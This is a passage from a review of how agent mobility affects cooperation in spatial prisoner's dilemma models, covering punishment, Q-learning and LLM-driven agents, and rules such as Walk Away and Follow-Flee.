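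Agents that align with their neighbours, though, soon form flocks that fly apart and never meet again. In the runs that Chen and colleagues show, agents stopped changing neighbours after a few hundred steps. Speed therefore determines how much the agents mix before the flocks settle. Afterwards each agent keeps the same partners at any speed, as if it were standing still.

Chen and colleagues use this to explain why their results differ from those of Meloni and colleagues, whose agents keep choosing new directions at random and so never settle. Settled flocks also allow cooperators and defectors to coexist. Some flocks consist entirely of cooperators, some entirely of defectors, and some of both, with defectors on the border or surrounded by cooperators.

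The 2009 flocks also suggest that the turnover of neighbours is what matters. With nine neighbours each, agents cooperated less when they started closer together. The number of neighbours was fixed, so crowding could not make an agent play with more of the population. But the nine nearest agents are closer in a dense crowd, so a step of a given length replaces more of them.

Groups can also form because the tendency to stay together evolves. In Joshi, Couzin and colleagues (2017), *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, agents on a plane inherit a strategy and a tendency to stick to their neighbours, and sticking to neighbours lowers their payoff. Their offspring start at random positions, so cooperators are not reliably born next to other cooperators. Cooperation was lowest at very low and very high mobility, where groups could not form,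 and higher over a wide range in between.

This happens because in some generations cooperators happen to be more cohesive than defectors, so they meet each other more often and multiply. Defectors evolve the same cohesion about a generation later and the advantage disappears, so the share of cooperators keeps rising and falling. Unlike many agents that choose where to go, these agents do not know who cooperates. But in the runs that show this cycle, the cost of cooperating was only a thousandth of the benefit it gave, a ratio far more favorable to cooperators than in the games above.

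### Adding punishment

Amor and Fort used the plane model to ask whether punishment could protect cooperators from fast-moving defectors. After playing a defector, a cooperator punishes it with a probability of 10 per cent, giving up 1 from its own payoff to reduce the defector's by 3. Punishment raised the highest temptation at which cooperation survived from just under 1.2 to 1.45, and the highest speed from about 0.2 to about 0.7. By the estimate above, neighbours moving at v = 0.7 stay together for only about one step.

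They also let defectors punish anyone and cooperators punish each other. At T = 1.1 and v = 0.2, a 5 per cent chance of such punishment still left everyone cooperating, but a 10 per cent chance led to full defection.

The average payoffs explain these results. If a cooperator punishes 10 per cent of the time, a defector loses 0.3 per encounter on average, so at T = 1.1 it earns 0.8 from a cooperator, less than the 1 that another cooperator would earn. Cooperators earn less from each other when they punish one another, since each loses payoff both by punishing and by being punished.

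| Punishment at T = 1.1 | Average earnings of a cooperator from a cooperator | Average earnings of a defector from a cooperator | Result at v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 | Everyone defects |
| 10% of defectors that meet a cooperator | 1 | 0.8 | Everyone cooperates |
| The same, plus 5% in other encounters | 0.8 | 0.75 | Everyone cooperates |
| The same, plus 10% in other encounters | 0.6 | 0.7 | Everyone defects |

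In the two cases where cooperation wins, a defector no longer earns more from a cooperator than another cooperator would, so on average the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles the stag hunt, in which cooperators depend much less on clustering. The higher limit on temptation is also consistent with this. At T = 1.45, a defector earns an average of 1.15 from a cooperator, close to the limit of just under 1.2 without punishment.

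Punishment in this model seems to work mainly by reducing the gain from defecting, and much less by keeping clusters together. With a 30 per cent chance of punishing defectors and no other punishment, cooperation survived at every speed up to 1 as long as T was below 1.45, which keeps a defector's average gain from a cooperator below 0.55.

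## What happens when agents learn whether to move?

For most of the agents described so far, the modeller sets how often they move. In the 2025 study by Mangold and colleagues, each agent learns from its own payoffs whether it is worth trying to move, but the modeller still sets p_d, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

The effect of mobility depends on what agents can do instead of moving. If they can copy their most successful neighbour, cooperators survive only when mobility is low, but if they cannot copy anyone, cooperation is lowest when mobility is low.

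### How the agents learn

The agents use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each agent keeps a table with two rows, one for when it is a cooperator and one for when it is a defector, and a column for each action it can take. Each entry estimates how much the agent will earn, now and later, if it takes that action in that situation. All entries start at zero.

After each turn, the agent revises the entry for the action it took:

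new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate in the row for its new strategy)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result counts, and the discount factor γ sets how much later earnings count. Mangold and colleagues used α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8. An agent that earns 3 every turn from the same action eventually estimates that action's value at 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the payoffs stop, the estimate shrinks by 15 per cent a turn and roughly halves in four turns, so these agents forget quickly.

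An agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate in its row. With a small probability it picks an action at random instead, which lets it discover options it has underrated.

The agents play the weak game on a 100 × 100 lattice with some empty sites, taking turns in random order. After a successful move an agent plays at its new site, but one whose attempt fails does not play that turn. In all the runs with movement, T is 1.4. The study compares three sets of actions:

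| Actions available | What an agent can use | Random choices | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect or move | Its own payoff | 2% of turns | 10 runs of 20,000 steps |
| Copy-the-best or move | Its own payoff and its best neighbour's strategy | 15% of turns | 20 runs of 100,000 steps |
| Copy-the-best, persist or move | Its own payoff and its best neighbour's strategy | 15% of turns | 20 runs of 100,000 steps |

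An agent that persists keeps both its strategy and its site.

### Agents that know nothing about their neighbours

Even when nobody can move, some agents that learn only from their own payoffs keep cooperating as T, the temptation to defect, rises towards 2, whereas cooperators soon die out under the fixed copying rules. Mangold and colleagues say this is because agents learn that nobody earns anything once everyone defects. But an agent that sees only its own payoff can't learn what everyone else earns.

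A simpler explanation is that in the weak game, an agent among defectors earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects. Its estimate for defecting therefore shrinks until it is no higher than its estimate for cooperating, and the agent sometimes cooperates. Each time it does, a defecting neighbour that plays with it earns 1.4, which restores that neighbour's estimate for defecting. The two strategies can keep replacing each other this way without clusters. If this is right, cooperation should fall in the strict game, where cooperating with a defector earns less than defecting against one. The study covers only the weak game.

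Giving these agents the option to move lowers cooperation slightly, and the mobility p_d then has only a weak effect. Cooperation is lowest on an almost full lattice. At all the lower densities shown, it is lowest when p_d is close to zero and rises somewhat as movement gets easier.

Mangold and colleagues attribute this to failed attempts to move. When p_d is near zero, or when the lattice has almost no empty sites, an agent that chooses to move usually stays where it is. If it is a cooperator, the defectors around it can keep exploiting it, and they learn that defecting benefits them.

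This reverses the usual result that slow-moving populations cooperate more. Slow movement helps when agents can repair their clusters by copying between moves. Agents that cannot copy have no way to build clusters deliberately, so fast movement has few to break up.

### Copying the best neighbour or moving

In the second set of actions, agents can copy their best neighbour or try to move, rather than choosing directly to cooperate or defect. A defector that moves remains a defector.

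Cooperation now vanishes at almost every density and mobility. It survives when mobility is low and the density is around 0.59, the percolation threshold. The best density for cooperation moves closer to this threshold as p_d falls. Mangold and colleagues point out that their curves resemble those from the 2007 simulations by Vainstein and colleagues, in which every agent followed fixed rules.

The resemblance is partly built in, because copy-the-best is one of the two actions. Agents learn how often to use this rule rather than discovering it. The first set of actions doesn't include the rule, and mobility has a different effect there.

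Learning also changes how clusters grow. Under the fixed rules, drifting defectors join a cluster when they reach a flat edge. A learning defector that prefers to move copies only when it chooses at random. With two actions and 15 per cent random choices, it copies on 7.5 per cent of its turns. Clusters therefore gain few members from passing defectors, which may be why cooperators survive in such a narrow range of densities.

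Mangold and colleagues show the effect of speed in two runs at a density of about 0.593, both starting with the strategies laid out in stripes. With p_d = 1, defectors invade the cooperative areas and the population is heading for defection by step 110. With p_d = 0.01, clusters of cooperators remain after 100,000 steps. Because the stripes start cooperators in clusters, these two runs show how well clusters survive but not how they form. The averages over many runs, which start from random positions, do show cooperators forming clusters when mobility is low.

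The random choices probably contribute to the collapse at high mobility. A cooperator that has learned to copy still tries to move in 7.5 per cent of its turns, so it leaves a two-by-two block surrounded by empty sites with probability 0.075 × p_d per turn.

- At p_d = 1, the chance that at least one of the four cooperators leaves is about 27 per cent if each takes one turn, so the block stays whole for about four turns each.
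- At p_d = 0.01, the chance is about 0.3 per cent, and the block stays whole for over 300 turns each.

Mangold and colleagues kept the rate of random choices constant within each run, so clusters in a fast population would keep losing members even if every cooperator learned to stay put. Lowering the rate as agents gain experience would show how much of the collapse comes from roaming defectors and how much from cooperators that leave at random.

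### Why do defectors learn to roam?

With these two actions, the agents that choose to move are mostly defectors. Mangold and colleagues saw this in maps of strategies and actions, and confirmed it with the correlation between the two maps over time in several runs at p_d = 0.1 and a density of 0.6.

An obvious explanation is that a defector among defectors earns nothing by staying, while a cooperator in a cluster loses by leaving. The table gives small cases at T = 1.4 to check this, assuming that an agent that copies a strategy then uses it in play, and that the sites around each block are empty.

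| Agent | Payoff if it copies | Payoff if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Defector with only defecting neighbours | 0 | Usually 0, but 1.4 or more beside a cooperator |
| Cooperator in a two-by-two block | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperator with no cooperating neighbours | 0 | Usually 0, but 1 or more beside a cooperator |
| Defector touching a two-by-two block | 1, as a new cooperator | 1.4 one time in three, otherwise 0 |

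The first two cases support the explanation. A defector surrounded by other defectors can only gain by moving, and a cooperator in a block loses 2 in payoff if it leaves.

The third case shows that agents have reason to move when they earn nothing, which can also happen to cooperators. A cooperator that has lost its cluster has the same incentive to wander as a defector, though it stands to gain less. Defectors typically move more because they more often earn nothing from their neighbours. They convert or outlast the cooperators they exploit, which leaves them among other defectors.

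The incentive is also weaker than it looks, because an agent's table does not record where the agent is. A defector uses the same row whether or not it is next to a cooperator, so the entry for moving mixes the results of moves from good and bad places, with the most recent counting most. A defector keeps roaming as long as some recent moves have led it to a cooperator it could exploit. Once the cooperators are gone, every estimate shrinks towards zero and neither action is better than the other.

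The fourth case suggests a different explanation for part of the correlation. In this set of actions, agents can change strategy only by copying. A defector that touches a healthy block becomes a cooperator if it copies, and is then counted as a cooperator that copies, but it remains a defector if it moves. Even if agents chose between the two actions by tossing a coin, some of the defectors that copied would become cooperators, so movers would be over-represented among the remaining defectors.

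So the correlation may arise both because defecting makes moving more attractive and because moving keeps an agent a defector. Mangold and colleagues could separate these effects by letting agents choose at random, with no tables, and measuring the correlation that remains. They did not run that control or publish the agents' estimates, so it is reasonable to infer that defecting makes moving more attractive, but nobody has yet tested this in their model.

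The maps record what agents chose, whether or not the attempt to move succeeded. The difference in choices is therefore real, not just an appearance created by cooperators having fewer empty sites around them. For the same reason, the maps do not show how far the defectors moved. At p_d = 0.1, at least nine in ten attempts failed.

### Persisting agents as a shield

The third set of actions adds the option to persist. With it, cooperators survive at more combinations of density and mobility, and the peaks in cooperation near the percolation threshold are higher. The gain is clearest at low mobility just below the threshold. At that density, the second set led to full defection at most mobilities, while the third leaves a substantial share of cooperators. Slow populations still cooperate more than fast ones.

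Snapshots from this region show clusters of cooperators that contain both copying and persisting agents, with mostly mobile defectors around them. Mangold and colleagues describe a symbiosis between the two types of cooperator. The persisting agents stand between the copying agents and the defectors, which keeps the copying agents from seeing a defector's high earnings and imitating it. The persisting agents in turn earn more inside a cluster than they would alone.

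When a two-by-two block of cooperators loses a member, the remaining L of three shows how this could work. If a defector moves into the gap and both ends of the L copy it, the L is destroyed. If both ends persist in cooperating, the middle cooperator does too, because its neighbours earned only 1 each and it has nothing better to copy. The defector keeps exploiting the two ends, but the group survives.

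The reason an exploited agent would learn to persist is less obvious. In the L, an end cooperator that persists earns 1 a turn from the middle cooperator, so its estimate for persisting settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If it copies the defector, it earns 1.4 at once, plus 0.8 times what it expects to earn as a defector. Copying looks better only if it expects to earn more than 4.5 as a defector, or 0.9 a turn. An agent that has recently spent time among other defectors, earning nothing, will therefore prefer to persist.

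Like empty sites, persisting agents stop a strategy from spreading, in their case because they do not look at their neighbours.

Part of the study's evidence for shielding is that adding the option to persist changes nothing when nobody can move. The benefit appears only when defectors can reach the clusters, as one would expect from a barrier against intruders.

Another possible explanation is that agents move less. With three actions, random choices lead an agent to try a move in 5 per cent of its turns, compared with 7.5 per cent with two, so clusters lose members a third more slowly. This probably explains only a small part of the effect, because the second set of actions gave full defection just below the threshold at most mobilities, and lowering p_d by a third would not have changed the outcome at most of those mobilities.

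There is only one kind of agent, although the word "symbiosis" suggests two. Any agent can persist on one turn and copy on the next, and Mangold and colleagues treat all agents that currently choose a given action as a population. Inside a cluster, persisting and copying have the same result because all the neighbours cooperate, so only the border matters for the shield. Cooperators at the border that copy a defector drop out of the cluster, while those that persist stay in it, so a border of persisting agents could form even without much learning. The snapshots are consistent with the shield, but Mangold and colleagues do not measure whether persisting agents are more common at the border than inside.

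### Testing causes by changing what agents have learned

A later model of learned movement has the controls that this one lacks. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators give up some payoff to produce a resource that everyone consumes and that spreads slowly to neighbouring patches. Crowding lowers every agent's payoff. Agents never change type. Each one observes the resource level and crowding in its own patch and the two next to it, then uses its own Q-learning table to choose whether to stay, step left or step right.

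Zhang and Zhao stopped the learning after about 80,000 decisions per agent and watched how the agents behaved. They measured clustering by how unevenly cooperators were spread over the patches, on a scale where random placement gives about 1.

| Who had learned | Clustering of cooperators | Total payoff of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 0.94 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 0.94 | 2,205 |
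| Cooperators only | 24.7 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 7.9 | 1,977 |

Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, cooperators that had learned alone moved towards it 71 per cent of the time and away from it 8 per cent of the time. To test whether this preference caused the clusters, Zhang and Zhao replaced the tables with a simple rule that kept only the preference, and strong clusters still formed. When they changed the rule so that cooperators moved towards and away from the richer patch equally often, the clusters disappeared in all 50 runs.

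That is much stronger evidence than a correlation, and the same method would work on the lattice. One could edit the tables of trained defectors so that the defectors are as likely to copy as to move, then see whether the clusters of cooperators last longer.

Clustering did not benefit the cooperators. When only cooperators learned, each got more of the resource, but their average payoff fell from 3.38 to 3.23 because the patches were crowded. Each agent accounts only for the crowding it experiences. When Zhang and Zhao also penalized agents during learning for crowding others, the total payoff with both types learning rose from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as with random movement. On the lattice, each agent occupies its own site and loses no payoff to crowding, so cooperators there do gain from clustering.

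Agents also learned different behaviour depending on whom they trained with. Zhang and Zhao paired the same trained defectors with two groups of cooperators. Clustering fell from 11.0 to 7.9 among cooperators that had trained with those defectors, and rose from 24.7 to 45.6 among cooperators that had trained with randomly moving defectors. The lattice maps may therefore not show how defectors naturally behave, because the defectors' habits may suit only the cooperators they trained with.

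Some patterns also depended on how long the agents trained. When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters turned into bands that travelled round the ring, because most agents had come to favour the same direction. The bands appeared in all ten runs at both settings tested, but with longer training they could reverse or vanish. Mangold and colleagues note that the learning isn't guaranteed to settle down, because each agent's surroundings change as the others learn. They take the agreement with earlier results as a sign that it did settle in their simulations.

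Since no agent in the ring model can change type, it can show where cooperators go but not whether cooperation spreads.

### Learned speed in a game of three species

Learning when to move protects against the harm of fast movement in rock-paper-scissors, a game with a different structure from the prisoner's dilemma. *Decoding species coexistence* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three species that each hunt one of the others. In earlier models, where every individual had the same mobility, the species coexisted in moving spirals when mobility was low, but two of them almost always died out above a critical mobility.

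Jiang and colleagues let each species learn how fast to move, with seven speeds ranging from about 400 times slower than the baseline to about 400 times faster. All members of a species share one table, whose rows are the possible numbers of prey and predators among the four neighbours. The species first learned from random trials and then followed the finished tables.

Individuals learned to flee when only predators were near, to stay put when only prey were near, and to move away quickly when there was neither. These habits kept the chance that any species died out below 10 per cent over the whole range of baseline mobilities, including the highest, where extinction was almost certain when everyone moved at the same rate.

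One would expect a defector that could see its neighbours to stay beside cooperators and leave empty areas. The lattice defectors lack this information, so they can learn only a general tendency to roam.

Adaptive movement did not save cooperators in the study by Mangold and colleagues, for two likely reasons. In the cyclic game, every species benefits from learning to flee because each is both predator and prey. On the lattice, defectors have nothing to flee from, and cooperators can detect a neighboring defector only by copying. The rewards also matter, since extinction became likely again when Jiang and colleagues rewarded kills far more than survival, or survival far more than kills.

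### When moving does not use up the turn

Cooperators fare better in some other learning models. *Q learning based migration leading to spontaneous emergence* studies an earlier version of the mobile prisoner's dilemma in which agents use Q-learning only to decide where to migrate, and their strategies change separately according to their payoffs. Cooperation came to dominate in dense populations, and the agents separated into groups by strategy.

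This conflicts with the results for the second and third sets of actions, where cooperators do best near a density of 0.59. One probable reason is that an agent in the model of Mangold and colleagues can either move or copy in a turn, but not both. A defector that keeps moving therefore rarely reconsiders its strategy, whereas one whose strategy changes by a separate process can still become a cooperator after it moves.

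Agents can also learn to avoid defectors without moving. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) let immobile agents learn which neighbours to play with. The agents came to prefer cooperators and formed clusters.

### Agents run by a language model

Researchers have begun to replace the simple agents in these games with large language models (LLMs). In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), nine such models play on fixed networks and cannot move. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) let LLM agents move.

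Their 100 agents live on a square plane 500 units wide with joined edges, and play with everyone within 50 units. At every step, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chooses whether each agent cooperates or defects and where it moves, up to 20 units away. The prompt lists the neighbours' positions and current strategies, gives the agent a personality and tells it to maximise its total payoff. Some agents also receive a record of their last few encounters with each neighbour. The model's weights stay the same and only its prompt changes, so it does not learn in the way a Q-learning agent does.

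The length of that record had a very large effect:

| Past encounters recorded per neighbour | Cooperators | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Randomly scattered agents would have about three neighbours each. With no encounters on record, the agents gathered into one large cooperative cluster. With one, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and with three, the population broke up into scattered defectors.

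A longer memory did not help cooperation, although players of tit-for-tat need memory to repay it. As the record grew, the model's explanations of its choices became more negative in tone, even in the first 30 steps, and referred more often to past defections. Hishiki and colleagues conclude that a longer record makes the model more distrustful. The personalities made this worse. Without them, 51 per cent of agents still cooperated with three encounters on record, though that figure comes from only three runs.

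The defectors had a clearer reason to disperse than those on the lattice. In this game, two defectors within range of each other both lose payoff, while a lone agent loses nothing. A defector surrounded by defectors therefore gains by leaving even if it never finds a cooperator, whereas in the weak game it gains only if it finds one.

Defectors tended to drift left and cooperators towards the upper right, although no direction was better than another in the game. Hishiki and colleagues suspect a bias in how the model chooses angles.

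These agents could move up to 40 per cent of their interaction range in one step. In Meloni and colleagues' model, randomly moving agents always ended in defection above about a quarter of that speed. Without a record of past encounters, the learning agents still cooperated 90 per cent of the time. All the runs had the same speed limit, so they do not show whether slower agents of this kind would cooperate more.

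## Can fast movement help cooperators when agents choose where to go?

Fast movement can help cooperators if they use it to leave bad places and reach good ones. An agent that moves at random is as likely to abandon a cluster of cooperators as a group of defectors. Some models let agents decide only when to leave and then send them in a random direction, while others let them compare sites first. Both kinds have produced cooperation in sparse, constantly moving populations, where random movement would wipe it out if agents copied before moving.

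### Walking away from a defector

Rover, the roaming defector, left its victims before they could retaliate. In *Know when to walk away* (2004), Athena Aktipis let cooperators do the leaving. Agents meet in pairs and follow three rules:

1. If you have no partner, take a step in a random direction.
2. If your partner defected in the last round, step away.
3. If your partner cooperated, stay where you are.

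Two cooperators who meet stay together, while a defector loses each cooperator after one round and has to search for another. The agents only need to know what happened in the last round. In a later version, agents leave uncooperative groups, and Aktipis (2016) points out that very simple organisms can also leave a bad environment.

In Aktipis's original simulations, cooperators with this rule always took over when competing with randomly moving agents. Gibbons (2019), in *Promoting the Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemma Games*, argues that the set-up helped them because two agents could share a site, forming a pair that others could not easily break up. When Gibbons gave every agent its own site and made it play all its neighbours, cooperators took over in only 65 per cent of runs.

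### Moving to the best site in range

Helbing and Yu (2009), in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, let agents choose their destination as well. On each turn, one agent drawn at random does the following:

1. It works out what it would earn at every empty site up to M rows and columns away. With M = 5, it searches an 11 × 11 square.
2. It moves to the best of these sites if that site pays more than its own, and picks the nearest if several are equally good.
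3. It copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did.

Helbing and Yu set T = 1.3, P = 0.1 and S = 0 and filled half the sites of a 49 × 49 grid. They added noise by having agents ignore their neighbours in 5 per cent of turns and reset their strategy, choosing defection 95 per cent of the time. With copying but no movement, almost all agents ended up defecting. With movement but no copying, defectors formed large clusters and the pattern nearly stopped changing. When agents could do both, cooperators formed clusters that kept breaking up and re-forming.

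In a harder test, the population started with no cooperators, and the noise now also moved 5 per cent of agents to random sites in each step. Per step, about 5 per cent of cooperators became defectors by chance, but only 0.25 per cent of defectors became cooperators. In one run, defection prevailed for almost 20,000 steps until a few cooperators appeared side by side by chance. Cooperation then quickly spread to most of the population. All 50 runs eventually reached a high level of cooperation. At 10 or 20 per cent noise, the shift to cooperation often took fewer than 200 steps, because chance groups of cooperators appeared more often. The shift never happened when agents could not choose where to move.

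The companion study by Yu and Helbing found that cooperation also stayed high at M = 5 under other kinds of noise, including one that turned cooperators into defectors and vice versa. A temptation of 1.3 is mild, though, since it is just below the weak game's threshold of 4/3.

### Why choice reverses the effect

The small clusters from earlier sections show what changes. Take the weak game at T = 1.4, with four neighbours and the site-testing rule.

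When agents choose where to go, cooperators stop drifting away from their clusters. Each cooperator in a two-by-two block earns 2 and would earn only 1 at any other site next to the block, so none of them leaves. Under random movement at m = 0.1, the same block lost a member after about five rounds.

Cooperators can now also survive losing a partner. When a defector converts one of a pair of cooperators, the other earns nothing. If another cooperator is within range, the remaining one moves there on its next turn instead of copying its former partner.

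But the two defectors can follow, since they earn at least 1.4 at any site beside a cooperator. They also choose better sites than a randomly moving defector would. Suppose the surviving cooperator has joined a two-by-two block of cooperators and sticks out from one side. A defector in the corner between it and the block touches two cooperators and earns 2.8. The highest-earning cooperator in the cluster earns 3 but is not next to that corner, so the defector keeps defecting.

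Cooperators also want the corner, where their payoff would be 2, and they can get it because the site goes to whichever interested agent takes its turn first. Helbing and Yu observed that an empty site inside a cluster was more likely to go to a cooperator, as long as cooperators were the majority within range.

They also point out that two cooperators who become neighbours earn 2R between them, and both have a reason to stay. A cooperator and a defector together earn T + S, which is less under the game's usual conditions, and only the defector has a reason to seek the other out. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* (2015) makes the same contrast for agents that move between groups: random migration makes the groups more alike, while intelligent migration sorts agents by type.

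Helbing and Yu also put a single defector in the centre of a round cluster of 480 cooperators. When nobody could move, defection spread to the edge. With M = 5, it spread at first, but cooperators near the edge moved away and the cluster split into smaller ones. The defectors ended up on the outside of these clusters, where most of them copied a cooperator.

Cooperators are slow to escape in this way when S is 0, because a defecting neighbour doesn't directly reduce their payoff. Under this rule, a cooperator moves only once it has lost cooperating neighbours and can find more elsewhere.

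### Follow-Flee, a rule that needs less information

*Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* calls it a rather strong requirement for agents to work out the payoff at every empty site within five rows and columns. Its agents instead move based only on their previous interaction.

Gibbons designed a rule called Follow-Flee that uses only what an agent can see in the eight sites around it:

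1. If you have no neighbours, take a step in a random direction.
2. Otherwise, score your own site and each empty site around you. A site gains a point for each neighbouring cooperator it is next to and for each neighbouring defector it is not next to.
3. Move to the site with the highest score, choosing at random between ties.

Walk Away, as Gibbons adapted it, only penalises sites next to defectors. Follow-Flee also makes agents seek out cooperators.

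Gibbons placed 100 agents on a 25 × 25 grid, a density of 0.16, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every agent could move one site per step. After every 15 steps, offspring of the highest-scoring quarter of the population replaced the lowest-scoring quarter. The offspring started at random sites, so clusters could not grow by reproduction. Half the agents moved at random, with cooperators and defectors equally likely to do so. Follow-Flee led to full cooperation in 99 per cent of 3,000 runs, compared with 65 per cent for Walk Away.

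When the two rules competed directly, almost every run ended in cooperation. Only Follow-Flee survived in 36 per cent of runs, only Walk Away survived in under 1 per cent, and both survived in the rest. Cooperators using Walk Away stop once they have a cooperating neighbour, whereas those using Follow-Flee also stay with partners that move.

Gibbons then let evolution choose the rule. Each agent inherited a short code that determined what it did when it saw cooperators, defectors or both, and the codes started out random. On a 30 × 30 grid, about a third of runs ended in cooperation. In those runs, agents had evolved these responses:

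| Neighbours | Stay | Follow | Flee | Move at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cooperators | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Only defectors | 9% | 16% | 41% | 34% |

Selection acted more strongly on staying with cooperators than on fleeing defectors. Selection for fleeing may have been weaker partly because agents had no need to flee once the defectors had died out. A random step also often takes an agent away from a defector.

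A version with a longer code reached full cooperation in up to 93 per cent of runs on a 40 × 40 grid, and its most common result resembled Follow-Flee. When Gibbons placed offspring next to their parents, cooperation won almost every time under most settings. Follow-Flee evolved less often because reproduction was already forming clusters, so agents had less need to form them by moving.

### When the chase wins

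Defectors can use the same rules. Gibbons made defectors follow cooperators and flee other defectors, while cooperators used the evolved rule. Cooperators still won up to 100 per cent of runs at low densities. When agents played in pairs in these runs, the payoff was 2 for mutual cooperation and 2.5 for exploiting a cooperator. A defector that caught one cooperator therefore got 2.5 a round, while a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours got 4.

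High density favors defectors. Neither Walk Away nor Follow-Flee produced much cooperation on a 20 × 20 grid with a quarter of the sites occupied. Cooperators have too little room to escape defectors and meet them too often.

In *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games*, Buesser, Tomassini and Antonioni (2013) tested densities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and also found less cooperation at higher density. By contrast, when agents moved randomly and copied before moving, cooperators at T = 1.4 needed a density of at least 0.59. Agents that search for cooperators can find them without a connected population.

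Buesser and colleagues used a version of Helbing and Yu's rule. On each turn, an agent either updated its strategy or tested a number of random sites within a set distance and moved to the best. They ran 1,000 agents at density 0.5 and averaged the results over the whole range of prisoner's dilemmas with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0. With copy-the-best and eight neighbours, the average share of cooperators fell only slightly as agents were allowed to move farther, from 33 per cent at a distance of 1.5 sites to 31 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at 5.

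Helbing and Yu, by contrast, found that a longer range widened the set of payoffs at which cooperators were in the majority. The results may differ because Helbing and Yu's agents checked every site in range, whereas those of Buesser and colleagues tested at most 20 and so searched less completely as the range grew.

The distance over which agents play matters much more. On a full lattice with eight neighbours, a three-by-three block of cooperators is safe from the defectors around it. If agents instead play with everyone within three sites, each has 28 neighbours, so the central cooperator has 8 cooperating and 20 defecting neighbours and earns 8 + 20S. A defector at the border plays with 7 of the 9 cooperators and earns 7T. At S = 0 the central cooperator earns more only if T is below about 1.14, and at S = −0.1 it never does. With a playing distance of 5, cooperation was similar to that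 in a well-mixed population, even though agents moved.

The copying rule can also determine whether cooperators escape defectors. Buesser and colleagues repeated the runs with noisy copying. Their β is 1/K in the earlier formula, so a lower β means more noise.

| Copying rule | Chance of copying a chosen neighbour who earned 1.5 more | Outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
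| Copy-the-best | Certain, if that neighbour earned most | About a third cooperate on average |
| Noisy, β = 1 | 82% | Everyone defects |
| Noisy, β = 0.01 | 50.4% | Nearly everyone cooperates |

At β = 1 and above, cooperators did not survive even when agents chose where to go. This is probably because, as with immobile agents, the edge of a cluster is harder to hold when each agent compares itself with only one neighbour.

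At β = 0.01, copying is almost random, so a defector's higher earnings hardly help its strategy to spread. Agents still use payoffs to choose where to move, and this movement gathers cooperators into clusters. Defectors on the edge of a cluster have mostly cooperators to copy, so the cluster grows. Buesser and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits their finding that the result holds at every movement distance tested. But it relies on agents that choose places well while copying strategies almost at random, which seems odd.

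Defectors can also arise inside a group that has escaped. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) modelled agents that inherited a strategy, a rate of movement and a preferred direction, but could not see whether a site was good or bad. Groups of cooperators grew and travelled in one direction. Mutation then produced defectors inside these groups, which travelled the same way and exploited the cooperators until the groups almost died out. New groups formed only when mutation produced more cooperators.

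When Ichinose and colleagues switched off mutation of strategies, there was no chase. Cooperators multiplied without limit in 89 of 100 runs, and the population died out in the other 11. Moving away protects a group from the defectors it leaves behind, but not from offspring that mutate into defectors. Strategies also mutated constantly in Helbing and Yu's model, but cooperators there could look for better sites and regroup.

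### The cost of moving

In most of these models, moving doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. When S is 0, a cooperator whose only neighbour is a defector therefore loses nothing by leaving, since it earns nothing either way. If each step reduced its payoff, a cooperator would gain by leaving only if it found a partner soon enough and kept it long enough to make up the loss. Sparse populations would then be less favourable, since finding a partner takes longer there.

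The effort of searching looks like a less serious problem. Buesser and colleagues found that agents who tested one site per attempt cooperated slightly more than those who tested 20, at 41 against 33 per cent for the shortest distance. But moving carried no penalty in their model. Gibbons cites a 2015 model by Pérez and Janssen in which movement uses energy and agents share a resource. The resource lasted longest when agents moved a moderate amount.

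Bara, Santos and Turrini (2023), in *The Role of Space, Density and Migration in Social Dilemmas*, study a model in which defectors pollute the area around them and cooperators pay a fee to clean their own site and the four next to it. Every agent is harmed by the pollution at its own site, but moving is free. Each agent moves to the least polluted empty site within a distance M if that site is cleaner than its own.

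A lone cooperator stays put because its own site is as clean as any other. A lone defector with M above 1 never settles, since it pollutes every site it reaches. When it comes within range of a cooperator, it moves next to the cooperator. Bara and colleagues found that pollution drives cooperators away from defectors and that the cooperators eventually cluster. Migration helped keep cooperation stable in dense populations, the opposite of the pattern with Follow-Flee. Their agents respond to conditions at a site and can move more than one step, so a crowded neighbourhood does not trap them in the same way.

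### The option not to play

Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues (2019), in *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma game*, added a third strategy, abstaining. If either player abstains, both earn a fixed amount σ between 0 and 1. An agent on a lattice with four neighbours takes its turn as follows:

1. If it has no neighbours, it moves to a random adjacent site.
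2. Otherwise it plays, picks one neighbour and may copy it under the noisy rule with K = 0.1.
3. It then compares its average payoff per game with the average in its neighbourhood. The further below average it is, the more likely it is to step to a random empty site next to it.

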